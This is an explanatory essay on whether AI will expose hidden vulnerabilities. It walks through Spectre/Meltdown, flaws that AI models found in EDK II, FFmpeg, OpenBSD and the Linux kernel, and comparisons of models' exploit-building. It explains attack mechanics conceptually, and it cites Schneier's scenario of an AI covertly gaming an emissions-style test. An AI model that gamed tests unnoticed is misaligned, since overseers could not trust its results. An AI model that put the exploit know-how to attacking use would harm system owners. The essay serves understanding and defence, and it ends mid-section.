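# Undiscovered vulnerabilities in the world that advanced AI might find

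## What is the argument that AI will uncover hidden vulnerabilities?

A latent vulnerability is an existing weakness in a system that nobody has yet recognised and that someone could use to cause harm. People regularly find such weaknesses in software, and power grids, tax codes and the human immune system may contain them too. Since about 2021, security researchers, governments and artificial intelligence (AI) companies have argued that more capable AI will reveal many of them, perhaps faster than anyone can repair them. Two flaws in computer processors, which people found without AI, illustrate the concern.

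### Spectre and Meltdown

In January 2018 the public learned that most of the world's computers had a design fault in their processors. According to the discoverers' website, *Meltdown and Spectre*, the Meltdown vulnerability potentially affected nearly every Intel processor made since 1995, and Spectre affected almost every desktop, laptop, cloud server and smartphone.

Both flaws come from a technique that makes processors faster. Fetching a value from memory can take several hundred clock cycles, so instead of waiting, the processor guesses what the program will do next and starts on it. If the guess is wrong, it discards the work. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) reports that before the flaws were discovered, people had assumed these wrong guesses had no bearing on security. But data fetched during a wrong guess stays in the cache, a small and very fast memory,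 and a program can work out what is in the cache by timing its own reads.

To use Spectre, an attacker first gives the target program valid inputs, which train the processor to predict that a certain safety check will pass. The attacker then supplies an input that should fail. Before the check finishes, the processor acts on its prediction, reads a byte of secret memory, and uses that byte's value to choose which table entry to fetch. It then discards the results, but the table entry stays in the cache. The attacker times a read of each possible entry, and the fast one reveals the secret byte. Meltdown is a cruder attack in which a program tries to read memory that belongs to the operating system, and some processors carry out the next few instructions before blocking the access. *Meltdown* (Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) reports copying protected memory this way at up to 503 kilobytes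 per second.

Jann Horn, a 22-year-old at Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for security flaws, was the first to report either Meltdown or Spectre. According to *How a 22-Year-Old Discovered the Worst Chip Flaws in History* (Davies, 2018), he began reading Intel's manuals in late April 2017 only to check whether the hardware could handle some demanding code he had written. On June 1 he reported the problem to Intel, AMD and ARM. By December other researchers had brought Intel the same findings. In all, three teams found Meltdown independently, and both Horn and a group that included the cryptographer Paul Kocher found Spectre. Kocher called the overlapping discoveries "a crazy coincidence". Intel told a team from Graz University of Technology that they were the fourth to report this class of attack within months, according to a Wired article quoted by Gruber (2018).

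Anders Fogh, who had published a failed attempt at the same attack in July 2017, did not think this was a coincidence. *Behind the scenes of a bug collision* (Fogh, 2018) describes how about twelve years of published research on caches and timing had closed in on the flaw until it was "a single blind spot on the map". Fogh presents this as speculation, but it explains the timing of the discoveries better than chance does. If shared knowledge makes a flaw easier to find, we should expect rediscovery, in which a second party independently finds the same vulnerability, and not every second party will report it.

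This case illustrates most of the terms used below. Before anyone noticed them, the two flaws were latent vulnerabilities. Between Horn's discovery and his report, they were in effect zero-days, a term that strictly refers to software vulnerabilities unknown to those who could fix them, whether or not anyone else knows about them. The programs that the researchers wrote to read protected memory were exploits, which are working methods of using a vulnerability to do something the system's owner did not permit. A patch is a change that removes a vulnerability, and it protects a system only once it is installed. The makers of Windows, Linux and OS X had patches against Meltdown ready by early 2018, though these worked by avoiding the faulty hardware feature. Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues (2020) point out in a later article, also titled *Meltdown*, that repairing the fault itself requires replacing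 the processor.

The exposure window is the time between the moment an attacker could know of a flaw and the moment protection reaches the affected systems. Nobody can say when Meltdown's window opened. One could argue for 2016, when, on Fogh's account, the surrounding research was in place, or for much earlier, since Hackaday (2018) mentions a paper from the early 1990s that warned of the danger in general terms. The repair work could also have alerted attackers. The Taipei Times (2018) reports that the Graz researchers saw how hard large companies were pushing to get an obscure change into Linux and inferred that there must be a bigger attack behind it. Nobody knows whether an attacker made the same inference, because Meltdown attacks leave no trace in ordinary log files.

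### Revealing a danger and creating one

Horn revealed a weakness that had been in processors for two decades before he read their manuals. This reference is about AI finding, or helping to find, existing weaknesses like that one.

Creating a new danger is different from finding an existing vulnerability. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) warn that AI could help people make dangerous technology "we cannot presently imagine", meaning things that do not exist yet. But the two can overlap. The paper cites a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed a system for designing medicines so that it rewarded toxicity. Within six hours it had produced 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, some of them new molecules. The molecules are inventions, but any that worked would exploit a weakness the human body already had. The same is true of an engineered virus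 that evades the immune system. So the argument about hidden vulnerabilities also covers some new creations, but more or less only in biology.

AI models also have weaknesses of their own. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a 2026 survey of AI and critical infrastructure, distinguishes attacks on AI, such as stealing a model or tampering with the data that goes into it, from attacks that AI makes possible. Attacks on AI are a real problem, but securing every AI model would not remove flaws in other technology, such as Meltdown in processors.

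### From loopholes to zero-days

Most recent versions of the argument concern language models. A language model is a program trained on enormous amounts of text and computer code to predict what comes next, which enables it to write and analyse both. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can repeatedly run programs, look at the results and choose its next step without human help. SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Signals a New Era in AI-Powered Cybersecurity* describes how researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave an agent a one-paragraph request to find a security flaw. The agent read the code, tested its guesses against a running copy of the program, and wrote a report with a working exploit.

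The security researcher Bruce Schneier made the argument before such AI existed, and applied it more broadly than most later writers. Schneier (2021), *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity*, covers tax codes, financial markets and legislation as well as software. It asks how many unknown loopholes an AI would find if someone fed it the world's tax codes: "Dozens? Thousands? We have no idea." Schneier also argues that an AI could exploit a loophole without anyone intending it to. Volkswagen's engineers knew they were cheating when they programmed cars to detect an emissions test and behave differently during it. An AI told only to maximise performance and pass the test might find the same trick without anyone, including its operators, noticing. Schneier expected defenders to benefit more in the end, because they could test new software and laws before putting them into force,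 but he worried about the period before that, when all the old rules would still be in place. Schneier (2024), *AIs Discovering Vulnerabilities*, similarly argues that once AI can easily find flaws in software, all legacy code becomes vulnerable.

As late as February 2025 this was still largely a forecast. The philosopher Adam Bales's *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025) listed the discovery of vulnerabilities among the ways AI might do harm, but called the hacking abilities of language models at that time "rudimentary". Fourteen months later Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that had found thousands of zero-days, and said it would not release the model generally. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the most economic version of the argument: many flaws go unnoticed for years because few experts have the skill to find them, AI has sharply cut the cost of that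 skill, and the skill will soon spread to people less careful than Anthropic. Anthropic sells the product, so its description of the stakes should be read with some caution.

Government agencies have made similar claims, though. Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote in April 2026 that AI would make software flaws easier, faster and cheaper to find and exploit. He added, as Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats* reports, that the long-term effect could be positive if technology suppliers used the same tools. In June the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint call to action. Their claim is narrower than Schneier's, since it doesn't depend on a large hidden supply of flaws. The Australian announcement, ASD's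 *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026), emphasises that AI shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation, so assumptions about risk can go out of date "in months, not years".

### The argument in premises

Put together, these statements amount to four premises and a conclusion.

1. Important systems contain serious flaws that nobody knows of.
2. The flaws stay hidden because searching for them costs too much, or because nobody has had the idea that would lead to them.
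3. More capable AI removes these obstacles, unevenly and in ways that are partly unpredictable.
4. Some of those who gain the ability will do harm with it, or will act before fixes are in place.
5. So rising AI capability brings exposure whose size nobody can know beforehand.

After Spectre, it is hard to doubt that unknown flaws exist. Schneier (2018) noted in *More Spectre/Meltdown-Like Attacks* that by November 2018, researchers who now knew where to look had found seven more attacks of the same family. It is much less clear how large the stock is, meaning all the latent vulnerabilities that exist in a given system or domain at a given time. If increasingly powerful searches of the same system kept finding almost nothing, that would count against the premise that many flaws remain in it. Even clearing out a system's flaws once would not settle the question permanently, because developers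 keep adding code. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026), a mathematical model of flaws in a company's network, treats the stock as a pool that refills.

Anthropic stresses that flaws stay hidden because expertise is expensive, but Spectre seems to have stayed hidden because nobody had thought of the idea. Horn found the relevant facts in Intel's own manuals, which he read with the right question in mind. The premise would be weaker if most newly found flaws had been hidden by something that a cleverer or cheaper search can't get around, such as secret source code or undocumented hardware. Another objection is that even if the premise is true, it matters less because criminals with plenty of unpatched machines to choose from have little need for new flaws. Most cyberattacks use known vulnerabilities that companies have not yet patched, as Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new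 flaws in hours* (2026) points out.

The claim about AI's abilities has two parts, which depend on different evidence: that stronger models find vulnerabilities older automated tools miss, and that their abilities grow too unevenly to forecast. If the first part were false, AI would not be removing the obstacles. If only the second were false, AI's effect would be predictable, and much of the conclusion would no longer follow. Schneier's 2021 essay gives a reason to expect AI's abilities to be uneven. To find a loophole, an AI needs rules in a form a computer can process, a goal, and feedback on whether an attempt worked. Software meets all three conditions, since an exploit either runs or fails. Laws meet them only partly because they are ambiguous, and Schneier thought this ambiguity would protect most human institutions for a while. Even for software, *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a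 study of export controls on AI, describes the tools as still unreliable and hard to validate.

If enough people can find hidden vulnerabilities, someone seems likely to misuse that ability, and Hendrycks and colleagues stress that one actor is enough. Every known discoverer of Spectre and Meltdown reported the flaws. This is mildly reassuring, but the record would not include anyone who found them and kept quiet. The ability is also spreading. According to Axios, by June 2026 some open-source models, which anyone can download, were finding bugs about as well as Mythos.

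Fixes can come too late even when attackers don't find the flaws first. Security teams have usually assumed that discovery is scarce, so finding more flaws makes everyone safer. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* models newly found flaws as joining a repair queue that people can work through only so fast. Once usable findings arrive faster than that, the backlog grows, sorting the urgent from the trivial gets worse, and known flaws stay open for longer. Attackers can also use a published patch to work out what to target. Axios reports that Mythos built 8 working exploits from 18 security patches for the Firefox browser.

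The best evidence against this premise would be a record of defenders getting each new capability first and installing fixes before exploits appear. Anthropic restricted Mythos to selected organisations to give defenders that head start. But access to the strongest models depends on money, infrastructure and sometimes, as *Sovereign by necessity* emphasises, another country's export decisions. Some defenders could therefore have had no head start even if the average record were good.

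If all four premises hold, the world is exposed to a risk of unknown size, which may be small. The premises are consistent with a few bad years of patching followed by safer software than before, which is roughly what Schneier and Horne hope for. The much stronger claim that something still undiscovered could ruin a civilization needs its own evidence. Nick Bostrom pictures such a discovery as a black ball in an urn of inventions.

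## How can a serious flaw go unnoticed for decades?

Old flaws that have finally been found can help us test whether flaws stay hidden because searching takes a lot of work or because nobody has had the right idea. In 2026 AI models found three software flaws that had survived for between 16 and 27 years, and in each case we know something about who had looked at the code before and with what tools. One flaw was in code that nobody was responsible for maintaining. Another was in a place that testing tools could not reach, and the third came from two mistakes that were harmless until someone combined them. Sometimes the necessary facts are all public but scattered across fields whose researchers don't read each other's work, and the clearest example comes from medicine.

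### Code without an owner

When a computer switches on, the first software to run is its firmware, which starts the hardware and then loads the operating system. Most hardware makers build their firmware from EDK II, free code that the TianoCore project maintains. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes a flaw that one of the company's internal research models found in EDK II.

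The flaw is in the part of EDK II that lets a machine load its operating system over a network, as companies often do when setting up many servers. During startup, the machine may receive error messages from the network, and the firmware copies each one into a 504-byte space. *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (Faisal, 2026) describes two mistakes in the copying. If a message is too long, the code copies a number of bytes equal to the excess, instead of the number that fit. And if a message arrives in several pieces, the code moves too far along after each piece. By this description, a 600-byte message that arrives in one piece does no damage, because the code copies only 96 bytes. But with a 1,200-byte message, the code copies 696 bytes, and the last 192 overwrite whatever the firmware stores next to the 504-byte space.

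An attacker who can reach the machine over the network during those seconds or minutes can crash it, or run their own code on it if they know its firmware version. According to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026), Google's researchers used the flaw in a lab to start an unauthorised operating system even though Secure Boot, which should prevent this, was on. TianoCore rated the flaw's severity 9.5 out of 10.

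The package that contains the flaw has had no designated maintainer since mid-2023, and in February 2026 TianoCore ranked it as the most urgent of its unmaintained packages. Code like this is easy to neglect because it seems to work, few people ever see it running, and each hardware maker can assume that somebody else has checked it.

But the missing maintainer can't be the whole explanation, because the flaw dates from April 2008 and was already 15 years old when the post fell vacant. Faisal reports that maintainers revised the code four times, that auditors reviewed it, and that it was a target for fuzzing, which is automated testing that feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. *PixieFail*, a January 2024 report from the security company Quarkslab, covers nine other vulnerabilities in the same package, all in its code for IPv6, the newer version of the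 internet's addressing system. The copying mistake had also been in the IPv6 code since November 2010, so the people who found those nine came close to it. Many people had looked at the package, but apparently nobody had the job of going through the dull parts line by line.

An AI system can do that job because it doesn't get bored. Google's firmware team found the flaw in May 2026, using a multi-step automated system built on the company's Gemini models. Before an engineer sees a possible flaw, the system cross-checks it, removes duplicates and tests whether an attacker could reach it. Anthropic's model found the same flaw in early September from the code alone, without crash reports to suggest where to look. On Faisal's account, it analyzed what an abnormally large error message would do at the copying step. An expert could easily have asked the same question, but would have had to ask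 similar questions about thousands of other pieces of code, nearly all of them fine.

Even a patient search needs someone to decide that neglected code is worth the computing time and to pay for it, and here it took two large AI companies. After a flaw is found, machines remain vulnerable until they receive the fix, which Anthropic expects to take months in this case.

### Inputs that testing tools never produce

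A flaw can go unnoticed for years even in software that many people use and test. FFmpeg, a free library for reading and writing video, is among the most thoroughly tested software in the world, and nearly every major service that handles video relies on it. People have written research papers about how to fuzz libraries of this kind. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model nevertheless found a 16-year-old vulnerability in the part of FFmpeg that decodes H.264, a common video format.

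H.264 divides each picture into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and groups the blocks into runs called slices. When FFmpeg smooths the edges between blocks, it sometimes has to check whether the neighbouring block belongs to the same slice, so it keeps a table of the slice number for every position in the picture. Each entry can hold a number from 0 to 65,535. Before decoding starts, FFmpeg fills the table with 65,535, which stands for "no slice here yet".

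The counter that numbers the slices can go past 65,535, the number that is supposed to mean "no slice". If a picture has 65,536 slices, numbered from 0, the last one gets that number. FFmpeg then compares a block in that slice with an empty position next to it, finds 65,535 in both places, and treats a neighbour that doesn't exist as real. It writes data outside the memory set aside for the picture and crashes.

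Ordinary video has only a few slices per picture, so normal files stay far below the limit. Random testing doesn't reach it either, because a fuzzer typically alters valid files, and to trigger this flaw it would have to pack tens of thousands of working slices into a single picture. Even if it had a 99% chance of getting each slice right, its chance of getting all 65,536 right would be about 1 in 10²⁸⁶.

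Modern fuzzers do much better than chance because they keep any altered file that makes the program run new code, then alter that file further. This works well when each step towards a flaw makes the program run code it has not run before. But the program runs more or less the same code on a picture with 5,000 slices as on one with 500, so the fuzzer cannot detect that it is closer to the flaw, and running it for another year would probably not help.

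Reasoning about the code does help. Anyone who reads the relevant lines and notices the size of the table entries, the unlimited counter and the value of the marker can work out that slice number 65,535 will cause trouble. They can then deliberately build a file with 65,536 slices and check that FFmpeg crashes. Mythos Preview searches for flaws in roughly this way.

People can reason like this too, yet nobody reported the flaw in 16 years. Its history may partly explain why. The awkward marker dates from 2003, when developers first added H.264 to FFmpeg, but according to Carlini and colleagues it became a vulnerability only in 2010, when someone reorganised the code. A reviewer who approved the marker in 2003 might have been right. Later reviewers would have had to reconsider an old decision that had never caused a problem.

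The FFmpeg case is better evidence of what an AI search can find than of how much danger is hidden. Carlini and colleagues do not consider the flaw critical. It lets an attacker write a few bytes in the wrong place, which they think would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

### Mistakes that are harmless separately

OpenBSD is an operating system known mainly for its security. In 1998 its developers improved the way it handles TCP, the protocol that computers use to send data reliably over the internet. The change contained a flaw that let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that responded over TCP, and nobody reported it until Mythos Preview found it 27 years later.

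TCP numbers every byte of data. The receiving computer tells the sender which bytes have arrived, and since the improvement it can report separate ranges. The sender keeps a list of "holes", which are stretches of data it has sent but the receiver has not yet confirmed. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, one computer has sent bytes 1 to 20 and the other has confirmed 1 to 10 and 15 to 20, so the list contains one hole, from 11 to 14. When a report arrives, the sender deletes any holes that the report fills. If the report reveals a new gap, the sender adds a hole to the end of the list.

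OpenBSD checked that the end of each reported range made sense, but did not check the start. By itself, this does no harm, because a report that confirms bytes -5 to 10 has the same effect as one that confirms bytes 1 to 10.

OpenBSD also mishandled the list. If one report deleted the only hole and also required a new one, OpenBSD tried to attach the new hole to the entry it had just deleted, and the whole machine crashed. A reviewer who spotted the dangerous line could reasonably decide that it would never run, because the two conditions seemed incompatible. In the example, the reported range has to start at byte 11 or earlier to delete the hole, but it has to start after byte 20, the highest byte confirmed so far, to add a new one.

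The way OpenBSD compared numbers allowed the seemingly impossible case. TCP's byte numbers go up to about 4.3 billion and then start again from zero, much as the hours on a clock start again after 12. OpenBSD decided which of two numbers came first by going the shorter way round, which gives the right answer for real data, where the numbers are always close together. But suppose the hole starts at 1 o'clock, the highest confirmed byte is at 3 o'clock, and an attacker sends a report with a range starting at 8 o'clock. Going from 3 to 8 takes five hours forward and seven backward, so OpenBSD places 8 after the highest confirmed byte. Going from 1 to 8 takes seven hours forward and only five backward, so OpenBSD also places 8 before the start of the hole. If OpenBSD had checked the start of the range, it would have rejected a number so far from the real data.

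A reviewer who noticed either mistake alone would have had a good reason to move on. To find the flaw, someone had to consider the missing check, the list and the clock arithmetic together. This is hard for people, who tend to stop thinking about a piece of code once they decide it is safe. A language model can consider many parts of a program at once, including those that look safe, and can test an odd combination by running the code.

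Even so, the discovery came from a large search, in which Carlini and colleagues ran the model about a thousand times on OpenBSD. They used a harness, software that gives an AI model tools, instructions and a way to check its results, to tell each copy of the model to concentrate on a different file. The runs together cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but, as they point out, nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. The total is therefore the fairer price of the search, and it is still low for a way to crash machines whose owners may have chosen OpenBSD for its security.

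### Facts that nobody has put together

All the information needed to find the OpenBSD flaw was in one program, but before anyone discovered Spectre, the relevant facts were spread over years of published research on processors. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, had called this kind of situation "undiscovered public knowledge."

Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, explain how published findings can imply something that nobody has noticed. Suppose one group of researchers publishes evidence that A affects B, and another publishes evidence that B affects C. Anyone who read both would suspect that A affects C, but if the two groups never cite each other, there may be nobody who has read both. Scientists deal with the growth of research by splitting into specialties small enough to follow, and the number of possible connections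 between specialties grows much faster than the number of specialties. Going from ten specialties to a hundred increases the number of pairs from 45 to 4,950.

Swanson's best-known example concerns Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold can cut off the blood flow to a person's fingers. Some medical papers reported that people with Raynaud's had abnormally thick blood, and others reported that fish oil made blood thinner. Swanson could find nothing in print that connected the two findings, and suggested that fish oil might help. Two years later, medical researchers reported the first clinical trial supporting the idea.

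*Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) describes a trial in which 32 patients took capsules of either fish oil or olive oil without knowing which. The researchers exposed the patients to water as cold as 10 degrees Celsius and timed how long it took for blood to stop flowing in a finger. After six weeks, the typical time in the fish oil group rose from about 31 minutes to about 46. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, which is not caused by another disease, the researchers could no longer bring on an attack in 5 of the 11 who took fish oil, compared with 1 of the 9 who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not benefit. So Swanson's guess was at least partly right, though the trial was small.

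It would have remained a guess without a trial. Swanson and Smalheiser stress that combining two sets of papers only draws attention to a connection that may be worth testing and does not prove it. They also admit they could not know whether someone had already thought of the same connection without publishing it, because they could search only what was in print.

The same method can uncover dangers. By 1996 Swanson and Smalheiser had seven examples, one of them about indomethacin, a drug that some studies suggested might protect against Alzheimer's disease. They found indirect evidence, apparently never reported before, that the drug might make patients' thinking worse, and they alerted neuroscientists. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* (Bekhuis, 2006) notes that Swanson also applied the method to the use of viruses as weapons.

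An AI system's obvious advantage here is that it can read widely. MEDLINE, the database of medical research that Swanson and Smalheiser used, already had 8 million records in 1996, far more than any person could read. But an AI system would also have to judge which connections matter. Swanson and Smalheiser's software listed the words that two sets of article titles had in common, and a human expert still had to decide which of them were meaningful. In 2004, *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* tested how well a computer could make that choice by itself. When the program ranked possible partners for Raynaud's by the number of links they shared with it, fish oil came 1,025th. A ranking based on information theory put it even lower, at 1,512th. Swanson had linked magnesium to migraine, and more than a dozen research groups later supported that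 link, but magnesium came only 166th and 458th on the corresponding lists.

Today's language models are very different from those programs, and may be much better at recognising a plausible connection. They would still face the problem that a medical guess can take months and dozens of patients to check, while a suspicious video file either crashes FFmpeg or doesn't. I'd expect

 AI to connect scattered facts about software sooner than scattered facts about the human body, for that reason.

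### The flaws missing from these examples

All of these explanations come from hindsight, and they overlap. The EDK II flaw was in code without a maintainer, but fuzzing had missed it too, so it could also be an example of a flaw that testing tools did not reach. Flaws may well stay hidden for other reasons. Carlini and colleagues mention a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' programs apart. The software was written in a "memory-safe" language, which is supposed to rule out this type of mistake, but the flaw was in one of the few places where programmers have to work without that protection. People may have searched such software less carefully because they trusted the language, although nobody has shown this.

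The examples are also a skewed sample. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory-handling mistakes, partly because a standard tool can confirm almost perfectly whether such a mistake is real, and partly because their team had experience with them. When they wrote in April 2026, developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found, so the team could describe only a few in detail. A search like this is much less likely to find a program that works exactly as its designers intended but whose intended behavior is unsafe.

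We can infer little about the flaws AI hasn't found from the ones it has. The same obstacles that hid the known flaws may hide the rest, in which case more patient searching should find many of them. Or the rest may depend on ideas that neither people nor current models have produced.

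## Do stronger models find software flaws that weaker ones miss?

AI has found old flaws in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and EDK II that people had missed, but a weaker model might have found them too if somebody had paid to run it on the same code. Testing this requires keeping the code, the instructions and the effort the same and changing only the model. Few tests come close to this. Those that do suggest that newer models are far better at turning a flaw into a working attack, but that their improvement at finding flaws is smaller and less certain.

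### The record up to 2025

In November 2024 Google announced that Big Sleep, an AI agent built by its Project Zero and DeepMind teams, had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a database program that most phones use. In August 2025 DARPA, the research agency of the US military, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which automated systems searched open-source programs for flaws planted by the organisers. The systems found most of these, along with some real flaws that the organisers hadn't known about. But all these systems combined language models with a lot of other software, so it is hard to say how much of their success came from the models.

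*How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* describes a simpler experiment from 2025 that did compare models. The security researcher Sean Heelan tested them on a flaw he had already found by hand in the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. The kernel is the core of the operating system, so an attacker who controls it can take over the machine. The login code could release the memory that held a user's record while other code was still using it. An attacker who then got their own data into that memory could make the kernel treat that data as the user's record.

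Heelan gave OpenAI's model o3 about 3,300 lines of code, roughly the minimum needed to understand the flaw, and told it what type of mistake to look for. o3 had no tools, so it could only read the code. In 100 runs it found the flaw 8 times, reported no flaw 66 times and raised 28 false alarms. (These total 102, so either a figure is slightly off or a few runs produced two reports.) Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and the older Sonnet 3.5 found it in none. With so few successes, o3's lead over Sonnet 3.7 could easily be luck, but its lead over Sonnet 3.5 probably isn't.

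Heelan then made the task harder by giving o3 about 12,000 lines of code. It found the known flaw only once in 100 runs, but another of its reports described a similar flaw that was new to him. Two connections can share one login, and if one logs out, the kernel frees the user's record while the other may still be using it. Reading this report, Heelan realised that his proposed fix for the original flaw was inadequate for the same reason. He estimated that o3 produced about 50 useless reports for every useful one.

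### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Heelan asked o3 only to find flaws. An attacker also needs an exploit, and building one takes different skills. For example, a flaw might let an attacker write a few bytes outside the memory that a program has set aside. Usually the program crashes. To take control, the attacker has to get something important, such as the address of the next instruction, placed exactly where those bytes will be written. Modern operating systems make this difficult by loading programs at random places in memory, so the attacker often needs another flaw that leaks the location. Browsers also run websites in a sandbox, which limits what a program can do even after an attacker has taken control of it. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview combined four vulnerabilities into one browser exploit that escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's.

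Models seem to have become good at finding flaws before they became good at exploiting them. A month before announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that its earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. OpenAI assessed its model GPT-5.6 similarly. Even Mythos Preview sometimes found a flaw but failed to build a working exploit for it, as with the "memory-safe" cloud software.

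### Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview

Anthropic regularly runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a programme that fuzzes important free software. The projects have about 7,000 entry points in total, which are the places where testers feed data into a program. A model gets one run at each entry point. Anthropic grades the worst crash the model can cause on a five-tier scale, from a basic crash at tier 1 to complete control over what the program does next at tier 5.

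Opus 4.6 and its smaller relative Sonnet 4.6 each reached tier 1 in 150 to 175 cases, tier 2 in about 100, and tier 3 only once, and neither reached tier 5. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2, where a model only has to find some way to break the program. That is a little more than twice as many as either earlier model. It also caused a handful of crashes at tiers 3 and 4 and reached tier 5 on ten fully patched targets.

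This is the closest thing to a fair test of discovery, since every model had the same number of tries at the same targets. However, runs with stronger models may last longer or use more computing, which could explain some of the doubling. Carlini and colleagues point out that a model that "finds" a known flaw may only be recalling it from its training data. That is less of a concern here, because taking over a fully patched program normally requires a flaw that nobody has published.

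Another test measured exploitation alone. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147, which runs the programs in web pages, and Mozilla had fixed them in version 148. Anthropic gave the models these flaws and asked them to write exploits for the old version. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. In 29 more attempts, it gained control of the processor's registers, which is most of the way to an exploit.

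Neither chance nor a slightly bigger budget can explain a factor of 90. But the figure counts successful attempts, and many of them may have used the same few flaws. The exploits also ran in a JavaScript shell, a stand-alone program for running the engine, rather than in the real browser, where an attacker would need another flaw to escape the sandbox.

Outside testing supports the claim about exploitation. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, into a single index, on which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The uncertainty is large, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months ahead. According to Epoch AI, sceptics who argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was just as good relied partly on results from an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview and partly on tests that were too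 easy to show a difference between the two models.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, also describes an improvement over earlier models, especially in simulated attacks with many steps. In one simulation, Cooling Tower, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI notes that every other model had failed all ten.

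### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

OpenAI ran a much larger search in October 2026. Its paper *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that an automated system found 948 local privilege escalation vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and drafted patches for them, at a cost of $1.2 million in API fees. Such a vulnerability lets an attacker who already has limited access to a machine gain root, meaning full administrator control, but it doesn't let an outsider break in over the internet.

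The model was GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI tuned for security work. Only a small number of approved customers could use it at first (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). OpenAI rates the model's hacking ability "critical", the highest level on the company's own scale. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) explains that the rating means a model has the potential to find and exploit unknown flaws across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

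Several groups of agents divided the work. *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (Leong, 2026) describes "scouts" that picked out promising parts of the kernel and "analysts" that read those parts for suspicious logic. The scouts cut the search to 2.8 million lines, about 7% of the code, according to *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026), from the Russian technology site OpenNET. Other agents then tried to trigger each suspected flaw on a virtual machine, a simulated computer they could safely crash. The last group tried to build exploits that worked with the kernel's usual defences switched on.

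OpenAI's system examined 2,308 possible flaws in Linux and reproduced 1,724 of them, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026). It built 1,169 working exploits, which covered 948 distinct vulnerabilities after OpenAI accounted for variants of the same flaw. It also produced 291 demonstrations of attacks that leak secret information. Human researchers reviewed the findings before reporting them to the Linux developers, according to an Axios report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026).

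The system could confirm about three quarters of its suspected flaws, whereas Heelan's o3 raised more than three false alarms for every correct report. The models are very different, but this gap may also reflect the set-ups, since o3 could not run the code to check its reports.

Most of the exploits would fail against a well-defended machine. OpenNET reports that OpenAI also tried them in the environment for Google's kernelCTF competition, which has extra protection and exposes much less of the kernel to attackers. Only 21 of them, about 2% of the total, gained root there, but human contestants had managed only 26 such exploits in all of 2026.

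In July OpenAI had run an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the kernel. It exploited 166 flaws in the same harness, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). The October run exploited 5.7 times as many flaws, but it also cost 2.4 times as much as the July run, which Radar Digital puts at $513,690. The cost per flaw still fell from about $3,100 to $1,279.

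That suggests GPT-6 Cyber was about 2.4 times as productive per dollar, and the true improvement may be greater. The easiest flaws usually turn up first, so doubling the July budget would probably have produced fewer than 332. The kernel had also received three more months of fixes by October. On the other hand, developers had added new code, and a dollar may not buy the same amount of computing with both models. Sources also disagree about which models did the work. OpenNET names GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Cyber, while Bot Mutiny and Slashdot name GPT-6 Cyber. If several models shared the October run, the result is weaker evidence about any one of them.

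A bigger problem is that 166 and 948 are both counts of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol may have noticed hundreds of flaws that it couldn't exploit, which would fit OpenAI's view that GPT-5.6 is better at finding flaws than exploiting them. The comparison shows that the whole process from search to exploit improved a great deal, but not which part improved most.

Another test, ExploitGym, shows that exploitation improved. Each model receives the description of a known flaw and must write an exploit for it, so the test measures exploitation alone. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%, up from 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. The new score may be closer to the maximum than it looks. Epoch AI reports that the test's creators think only 60 to 70% of the flaws allow the kind of exploit required.

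### The Firefox counts

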